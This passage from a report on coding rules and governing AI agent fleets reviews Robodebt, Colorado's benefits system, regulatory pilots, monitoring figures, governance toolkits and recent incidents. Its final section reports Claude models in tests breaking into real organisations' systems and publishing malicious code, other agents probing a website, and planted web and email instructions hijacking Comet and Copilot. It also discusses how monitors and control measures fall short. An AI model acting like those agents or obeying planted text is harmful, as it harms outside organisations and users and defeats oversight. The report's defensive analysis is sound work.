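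Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would suit any organisation that codes its rules. The Commission recommended that legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation should accompany the proposal to Cabinet. Business rules and algorithms should be open to independent experts. If a policy is meant to spare some group, the technical specification should set out how. The agency should also have a system for spotting tribunal decisions that raise wider legal questions. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, reports that the government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023.

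### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

Colorado's errors came from the people who wrote the code. Citron, in *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 law review article, examined the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to decide who could receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), food stamps and other welfare benefits. A private contractor, EDS, built the engine, and state programmers wrote the eligibility rules into tables that the engine applied. By April 2007, they had put more than 900 incorrect rules into those tables. Some refused people whom the law covered, and others paid people whom it excluded:

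| Benefit | What the code did | What the law required |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | Applied income and asset limits to patients with breast or cervical cancer | No such limits |
| Medicaid | Refused pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility" | No such condition |
| Food stamps | Cut off people with past drug problems | A drug conviction alone did not disqualify them |
| Food stamps | Ignored phone bills as a household expense | Phone bills counted |
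| Food stamps | Paid college students who worked too few hours | Students had to work 20 hours a week |

Citron blames much of this on programmers who didn't know benefits policy, and the consultancy Deloitte partly agreed in a 2005 review. She also points to the law's complexity. Federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might well be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The student programmers Escher and colleagues studied made similar mistakes with a much shorter text.

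A form can also change a rule. Florida's online benefits application made people choose their status from a menu. In 2005, that menu had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf. State law entitled those relatives to apply, but the online form was the only way to do so, and staff couldn't override it.

The figure of 900 comes mainly from Colorado's release notes, where programmers recorded each correction. It therefore includes only errors that somebody found, and Citron suspects that many would have stayed hidden if the system had failed less spectacularly. Deloitte counted 175 separate defects in the Medicaid rules in 2005. In 2006, the state auditor found at least one error in 72% of sampled food stamp applications and 41% of sampled Medicaid cases. Newspapers reported individual cases, and a legal centre sued on behalf of people who had lost benefits or waited too long for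 them.

Colorado's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. The wrong rules probably don't explain all of that rise, since staff were also learning a new system. The state tried the system in a few counties for only 20 days before using it everywhere, and according to Citron, EDS didn't test whether the coded rules matched the policy.

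Known errors could last for years. The *Denver Post* reported on the rule for cancer patients in May 2005, and programmers corrected it in March 2007. In the meantime, officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds for the system's faults, and caseworkers entered fictitious data to get the right result. The fictitious data may have helped the applicant, but it left false facts in the state's records, where other rules could use them.

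Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions, but hundreds of thousands of errors still got through. Citron attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it, and concludes that human review made little difference. That conclusion may be too strong, because the studies she cites come largely from other fields, such as aviation, and she has no count of the errors that caseworkers caught. The workarounds also show that some caseworkers knew the computer was wrong.

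Applicants had the right to appeal but often lacked the information to use it. Notices didn't explain why benefits had stopped, and one family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months. The system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, so a family couldn't tell whether the error was in the income on file or in the coded rule. A modern policy engine, which logs the rule behind each decision, could largely prevent this failure.

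Other states had similar problems to Colorado's. A 2007 audit of Texas's system found wrong food stamp decisions in four of six test cases. A class action in California alleged that software had cancelled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people because they had missed an annual review that no law required.

The Colorado system is still running and still attracts complaints. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that a moderately complex application could take a caseworker through 80 screens, and that the state repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for food stamp errors. *Reform the CBMS* (2025), from the advocacy group Colorado Center on Law and Policy, says that many people have lost Medicaid because the system failed to recognise documents they had submitted. It also cites a 2023 audit that found that over 85% of people refused for not providing information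 had never been told what was missing. In 2026, the Colorado General Assembly ordered a redesign of benefits delivery. It will replace the existing technology with modular systems built on open standards, and the state will keep control of their direction.

### Pilots and security checks

Other governments have tried coded rules more cautiously. UK banks must send regular reports to their regulators, and each bank has to interpret the instructions itself. In late 2017, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England held a two-week workshop where participants turned a reporting requirement into code that could pull the required information from a bank's records. The regulators then ran pilots with several large banks.

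With a shared program, a regulator could interpret its rule once instead of leaving every bank to do it separately. But the program works only if every bank describes a mortgage in the same way, so much of the work moves from interpreting the rule to standardising the data. The pilots didn't replace ordinary reporting, so they produced no error rate from live use. The regulators then started a broader programme to improve data collection, which prioritised common data standards and clearer instructions.

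In 2018, a team of policy staff, legal drafters and programmers on New Zealand's Better Rules project spent three weeks turning parts of two existing laws, on property tax rebates and holiday pay, into a form that software could use. The team found this difficult when the law had not been drafted with software in mind, and recommended that such teams develop the policy, the legal text and the code together. That way, a drafter who learns that a phrase can be read in two ways can still change it.

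The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, made the wider case for "rules as code" in its 2020 report *Cracking the Code*. It proposed that governments publish an official coded version of suitable rules alongside the text, so that businesses wouldn't each have to produce their own. The report drew on early projects and didn't measure whether the code was accurate or saved money. *Legislation as Code*, a 2021 New Zealand study, argued that such code should count only as an interpretation of the law, which a court could reject. If the code had legal force, a person harmed by a coding error might have no more authoritative text to appeal to.

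FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, launched an overhaul called 20x in March 2025. Suppliers had previously written long descriptions of their security measures. Under 20x, they provide machine-readable evidence that they meet a list of security indicators, and software checks as much of it as possible. The pilot started with low-risk services and then expanded to moderate-risk ones.

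Software can do many of these checks well. It can test every hour whether each administrator's account requires a second form of identification, while a written description may be out of date within a week. Software is much worse at judging whether the supplier's staff would handle a break-in competently. Faster approvals would benefit suppliers and agencies, but they wouldn't show that the approved services are more secure. To show that, someone would have to compare security failures among services approved under the old and new processes.

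### Who interprets the rule and who can challenge it

None of these favourable cases matches Robodebt in scale or in the stakes for individuals. The UK and New Zealand projects were trials, and FedRAMP's checks apply to companies with security teams. They show that careful coding is possible on a modest scale, but a benefits system that had run accurately for a decade would be stronger evidence. Such systems may exist but have gone unnoticed, because governments don't set up royal commissions to investigate programs that pay the right amount.

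Still, the governments differed in who interpreted the rules. In the UK and New Zealand, officials responsible for the rules worked directly with the programmers. In Colorado, programmers settled policy questions though nobody had asked them to. In Australia, lawyers read the law correctly, but their advice didn't reach Cabinet with the proposal. A company could likewise ignore an excellent privacy officer, so making someone responsible for interpreting a rule helps only if that person can stop the code from going live.

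Some agencies may now be moving toward systems where no one is responsible for interpreting the rules. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, describes US states that are experimenting with AI to administer benefits, including one agency that claims its system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". If nobody wrote down how the system interprets those rules, a lawyer has no written interpretation to correct.

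Appeals protected individuals better than they corrected the software. Tribunals ruled against averaging 29 times, about once for every 15,000 people who received an unlawful demand. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt while the same rule kept producing others. To get more from appeals, an organisation would have to use each successful one to check whether the rule itself was wrong, suspend the rule if it was, and look for everyone else affected. Because the same rule applies to everyone, fixing it can then help thousands of people who never complained.

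Outsiders exposed many of the errors in both countries. Tribunals, auditors, journalists and claimants' lawyers compared the results with the law, whereas the organisations running the systems had an interest in keeping them running. Robodebt was supposed to save money, and each false debt looked like a saving until somebody challenged it.

### How a fleet of agents differs

These systems applied set rules to fairly standard records, and their output was the decision. A policy engine instead checks an agent's actions, and if it blocks one, the agent may try another route. But an engine that blocks too many actions usually only delays the agent's work, while Robodebt's software caused harm directly by creating debts.

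An agent fleet can also accumulate errors much faster. Robodebt reached 433,000 people in a little over four years. The invented company with 5,000 agents makes 433,000 decisions in about ten and a half hours, although most of them matter far less than a demand for money.

The biggest difference may be whether the person harmed finds out. A person who received a Robodebt letter knew about the claimed debt and had a reason to object, even without knowing which rule was at fault. If an agent wrongly sends a customer's details to a consultant, the customer gets no letter, the consultant may not notice the mistake, and the log records an allowed action. The customer can't appeal unless the company finds the error and tells her.

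## Evidence from organisations that run many agents

A company can find a mistake like the misdirected email only if it knows which agents it runs and what they have done. A few companies have begun to publish figures on their own agents, suppliers publish tests of their products, and controls have failed in several known incidents.

### What counts as an agent

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the main internal platform of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. This company figure, reported by Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, 17 September 2026), excludes agents on Anthropic's other platforms and all those its customers run.

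The figure counts agents running at the same time. An engineer who sets 50 copies of Claude to work on 50 bugs adds 50 to the total, even if all the copies have the same permissions. A company that keeps a register of agents would more likely make one entry for each agent built and put to use. BCG's drug company, with its hundreds of agents, seems to have counted this way. The register is a better guide to how many rules a company needs, because copies can share a set of rules.

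Surveys measure how common agents are, but not how many each company has. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey between 4 May and 8 June. They defined an agent as an AI system that was built on a general-purpose model and could plan a task and carry out several steps of it by itself. They asked to what extent each respondent's organisation was using such agents in each business function.

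In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion reported scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. If the 595 respondents from large organisations were a random sample, the 40% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. But respondents answered for their whole organisation and may not know what other departments run. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells advice on adopting AI.

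The survey is good evidence that large companies are moving agents beyond trials. It doesn't show how many companies run thousands of agents, because a company with 20 agents and one with 20,000 could both describe themselves as scaling.

### A billion decisions in a month

Anthropic says it screens every action its agents take before it happens. According to Soni, the agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and the screening blocked about one in 47,000. That comes to roughly 21,000 blocked decisions, or nearly 700 a day.

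A billion decisions in August averages about 373 a second, or about 1,100 a day for each of the 30,000 agents. The invented company's 5,000 agents each took 200 actions a day, so at least one organisation reports checking every action on a far larger scale than this report has assumed.

Anthropic's figures are weaker evidence for policy-as-code specifically, because Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the screening as an "online monitor", which could apply coded rules, a language model's judgement or both. The method affects the cost of running the model. A policy engine would add almost nothing, but Anthropic found that the classifiers it uses to detect policy violations in a model's output can add more than 20% (cited in Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026, *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*).

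People at Anthropic see very few of the agents' actions. Mint reports that a second system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases go to a person. Even if each case took an hour, reviewing them would be little more than one full-time job, whereas the invented company needed 52 reviewers a day for a fleet one-sixth the size. But the invented company's reviewers approve actions in advance, while Anthropic's see these cases only after the agent has acted and so can't prevent the action.

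The block rate alone doesn't show how well the monitor works. If every block in August was correct, the same rate could mean that the monitor caught 99% of forbidden actions and missed about 215, or that it caught half and missed more than 21,000. Anthropic could narrow this range by having some agents attempt harmless but forbidden actions and counting how many the monitor stopped.

Techzine's *New AI runtime risks demand large-scale AI runtime telemetry* reports that Codenotary, which sells monitoring software for agents, monitors more than three million agent interactions a day for its customers and flags about 7% of them. That flag rate is over 3,000 times Anthropic's block rate.

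Codenotary's customers probably don't have agents that are 3,000 times worse. Its software flags excessive model spending and repeated retries, as well as leaked passwords and attempts to reach forbidden systems. Flagging an interaction is also much easier than justifying blocking it. Codenotary has a commercial reason to report a large number, and without an error rate, nobody can tell how many of the 210,000 daily flags point to real problems. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 2,200 people working eight-hour shifts.

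Srikumar and Nguyen warn that this has already happened in computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% report burnout. They argue that no mature system yet exists for monitoring as many agents as companies are deploying. They also quote Google, which has published a plan for monitoring its internal agents, as expecting "increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them".

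Part of their argument is that logging every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents would be impractical for a bank. A policy engine's log is much smaller because it needs only the facts and the verdict for each decision. At two kilobytes an entry, Anthropic's billion decisions would fill two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. If each entry also contained 100 kilobytes of the model's text, the month's log would take about 100 terabytes. A large company could store that, but searching it for subtle violations would be expensive.

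Outsiders can't check most of these figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that public information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and Soni reports that OpenAI will do the same for unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Regular publication would make changes easier to spot, provided the companies keep counting the same way.

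Neither Anthropic nor Codenotary compared a fleet under coded rules with a similar fleet under some other control. A company could do this by randomly dividing its agents into two groups, applying the coded rules to one, and having people judge a sample of actions from both without knowing which group is which.

### Registers, permissions and labels

The first condition for a guarantee, that the enforcement point intercepts every action, is hard to meet if the company doesn't know which agents it has. A register helps, but a registered agent can still bypass the enforcement point. *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), an assessment of 23 governance products by the analyst firm Frontier, warns that a product may list AI systems across a whole company yet control only some of them. A screen that shows 5,000 agents is therefore poor evidence that the company can stop them all. Frontier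 relied on public documents and cautions that a lack of public evidence doesn't prove a product lacks a feature.

Unregistered agents can commit many more violations than the policy engine misses through error. Suppose 1,000 of the invented company's 5,000 agents are not connected to the engine. If they take 200,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 breaks a rule, they commit 200 violations a day. At the earlier rate of one missed violation in every 100,000 decisions, the engine would miss eight a day among the other 4,000 agents.

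A company can use ecologists' method for counting animals to estimate how many agents its register leaves out. Suppose the register lists 4,000 agents. The security team independently finds 500 agents in a week of network traffic, and 400 of those are in the register. This suggests that the register covers about 80% of agents, so the total is about 5,000. The estimate will be too low if some agents tend to be missing from both lists, as an agent working inside an employee's browser might be.

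Some of the missing records may belong to other companies. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that the data on a bank's agents is spread across multiple servers, and that the companies holding it don't share it. The bank could require access in its contracts, but it would have to do this before it needed the records.

A registered agent may also have permissions it shouldn't. BCG warns that one team may take over an agent that another team built for a different purpose, along with permissions nobody has reviewed for the new work. If the coded rules grant those permissions, the engine will apply the rules as written and allow actions the company never intended.

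Comparing what each agent is allowed to do with what it has done can reveal excess permissions. If an agent has access to 40 tools and has used six of them in the past three months, somebody should ask why it needs the other 34. Some may be needed only rarely, such as a tool for closing the accounts at the end of the year.

A permission can be safe or dangerous depending on what the agent did earlier, so trimming the list of permissions won't remove every dangerous one. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The access is harmless when the agent posts a meeting summary, but dangerous once it has read a confidential document. A company using such an agent needs either a path-dependent rule, which takes the agent's earlier actions into account, or separate agents for reading confidential documents and posting to Slack.

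Excess permissions probably matter more now than they did two years ago. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action, such as editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. Excess permissions could therefore let an agent make payments that empty an account, as well as expose data from files it didn't need to read.

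The second condition, that the facts given to the rule are true, depends heavily on file labels. A company can measure their accuracy with a modest sample. Suppose 100,000 files lack the label "customer", and staff open 400 of them at random and find customer data in 12. The company should then expect about 3,000 of the 100,000 files to contain customer data, and the true number probably lies between 1,700 and 5,200. The email rule would let an agent send any of these mislabelled files to an outsider.

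That figure would be more useful to the privacy officer than the number of emails the engine has blocked. She could use it to decide whether to relabel the files or refuse unlabelled attachments until someone labels them. A company should repeat the sample from time to time, since agents also create files and may not label them.

### What suppliers offer as proof

According to InfoQ, Microsoft treats proof as one of four functions of AI governance, alongside policy, control and visibility. Its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit combines a policy engine with agent identities, sandboxes and audit logs. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party summary of the software, reports more than 13,000 tests, including 992 that check whether the toolkit conforms to ten written specifications.

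A conformance test gives the software a fixed input and compares the output with what the specification requires. For example, the toolkit is supposed to refuse an action whenever an error occurs while it evaluates a rule. A test of this could supply a broken rule and pass only if the answer is "deny". The 992 tests cover these areas:

| Area | Tests |
|---|---|
| Audit and compliance | 157 |
| Connections to agent frameworks | 152 |
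| Identity and trust | 135 |
| Security of connected tools | 127 |
| Sandboxing | 80 |
| Policy engine | 68 |
| Four other specifications | 273 |

These tests are useful because a bug in the engine could affect every customer, and an automated test can catch it before release. But they address only the third of the four conditions, that the engine applies the rule correctly, and parts of the first. Microsoft can't test whether a customer's rule matches the customer's handbook, which it has never read. For example, the toolkit would pass all 992 tests whether or not a customer's email rule missed pasted summaries.

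The same limit applies to the Microsoft specification that defines where in an agent's run a check can happen. Its conformance tests confirm that its .NET and Rust versions return the same verdict for the same snapshot of a session, so a company's teams can share one rule across the two languages without rewriting it.

However, the teams may not supply identical snapshots. Suppose the .NET team's program includes the agent's earlier tool calls and the Rust team's leaves them out. If an agent on each team reads a confidential document and then tries to post to Slack, the shared rule could block the .NET agent and allow the Rust agent, even though both versions conform to the specification. To find this fault, the company would have to test its own programs end to end, with an agent that actually opens a document and tries to post.

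The *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* summary also reports that the engine can handle 35,000 operations a second and typically evaluates a single rule in 0.012 milliseconds. That throughput is more than 90 times Anthropic's average decision rate, though a real decision might involve many rules.

Another reported result is that 0.00% of policy violations got through. Such a figure covers only violations of the coded rules. Sankar and colleagues also recorded no such violations in their customer-service tests, but some of the agents' completed actions broke the written policy.

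According to the summary, the toolkit covers all ten main agent risks listed by OWASP, a security non-profit, meaning that it has a control aimed at each one. For attacks that change an agent's goal, the listed control is that the policy engine blocks unauthorised changes. The customer still has to define an unauthorised change in terms the engine can check, which may be harder than installing the toolkit. The toolkit's automated evidence of GDPR compliance has a similar gap, because an automatic report can't establish whether two purposes are compatible.

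The toolkit's interception software runs in the layer between an agent's program and its tools, outside the operating system, so the documentation recommends keeping agents in separate containers.

Amazon has stronger evidence for Cedar, the language behind its policy product for agents. Amazon's proofs cover every possible request, not just one chosen example as a conformance test does. Like conformance tests, though, the proofs are about the engine and not the customer's rules.

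A buyer could ask either supplier for more relevant evidence. Frontier separates documented ways of controlling an agent from claims, product launches and previews. A buyer can make the same distinction by watching the product block a forbidden action in the buyer's own systems. Results from an existing customer would be better still, if independent reviewers had compared a random sample of allowed actions with the written policy. Customers may be reluctant to publish such results because the reviewers would probably find some violations.

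### Which conditions failed in recent incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests meant to involve only simulated targets. One model reached a database of real business records, and another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* explains that the test instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, knew this until additional monitoring revealed it.

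This was a failure of interception, since nothing blocked the route from the test machines to the internet. A policy engine would have helped only if the models' network traffic had to pass through it.

A coded rule could also have failed because of the facts it checked. In four of the six affected test runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. A rule that permitted attacks on the named target would also have permitted the attack on the real company, while a rule based on the test machines' network addresses would have blocked it.

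The models' judgement was inconsistent. Mondaq reports that one model considered whether its attack was real, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the calendar showed 2026. Another model realised that it had reached a real system and stopped. A company can't rely on every agent to notice when a system is real, which is a good reason to put the boundary outside the model.

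Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour, but the tests ran without them. Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks* reports that the company has since moved high-risk tests to more strongly isolated environments and required its outside evaluators to use sealed sandboxes. It has also built a classifier that can block attempts to escape a test environment and alert a person. The isolation addresses the fault that caused the incidents. The classifier is a backup in case the isolation fails, and it can make mistakes. Anthropic resumed external testing after about a month.

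Agents in other tests have also reached the internet. Business Today adds that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that one of the same Claude models took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. *Our latest work*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists a November report on three events in October 2026, when agents in an outside evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and attempted exploits. AI companies and their evaluators had known about the danger for months by then.

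Some failures affected products and systems in ordinary use. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a March 2026 incident in which an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. The invented company's agents would make about 83,000 decisions in two hours. An exposure like this could result from an unchecked action, a wrong label or a rule that allowed too much, so the outcome alone doesn't identify the condition that failed.

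They also describe two cases of planted instructions. In 2025, text hidden in a web page directed Perplexity's browsing agent, Comet, to a user's banking site to extract login details. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, let an attacker send an email that made the assistant send out a user's sensitive files. A gateway could block a banking site during an unrelated task, if somebody had written that rule and the browser's actions passed through the gateway.

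| Incident | Setting | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | Testing | Interception |
| A Claude model acted without authorisation on the live internet | Testing | Probably interception |
| Agents probed Epoch AI's website | Testing | Probably interception |
| Meta's agent exposed data | Internal use | Depends on the cause |
| Planted text misdirected Comet and Copilot | Products on sale | Interception, or no rule against the action |

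Anthropic's review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but this ratio is not a reliable failure rate for agents in general. The models in those runs had instructions to attack a target, unlike an agent that handles refunds. All six runs took place in one supplier's environment, and four involved the same organisation. They may therefore have had a single cause, in which case counting them as six separate failures would be misleading. According to Mondaq, this disclosure and OpenAI's nine days earlier, about an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, don't establish a pattern across the industry.

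The rate of the other incidents can't be calculated because the companies haven't said how many similar actions their agents completed safely. The disclosed incidents also exclude any that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's earliest dated from April, but the company started looking for them only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. To calculate its own incident rate, a company would have to count all the actions its agents took over some period and check a random sample of the apparently normal ones for violations.
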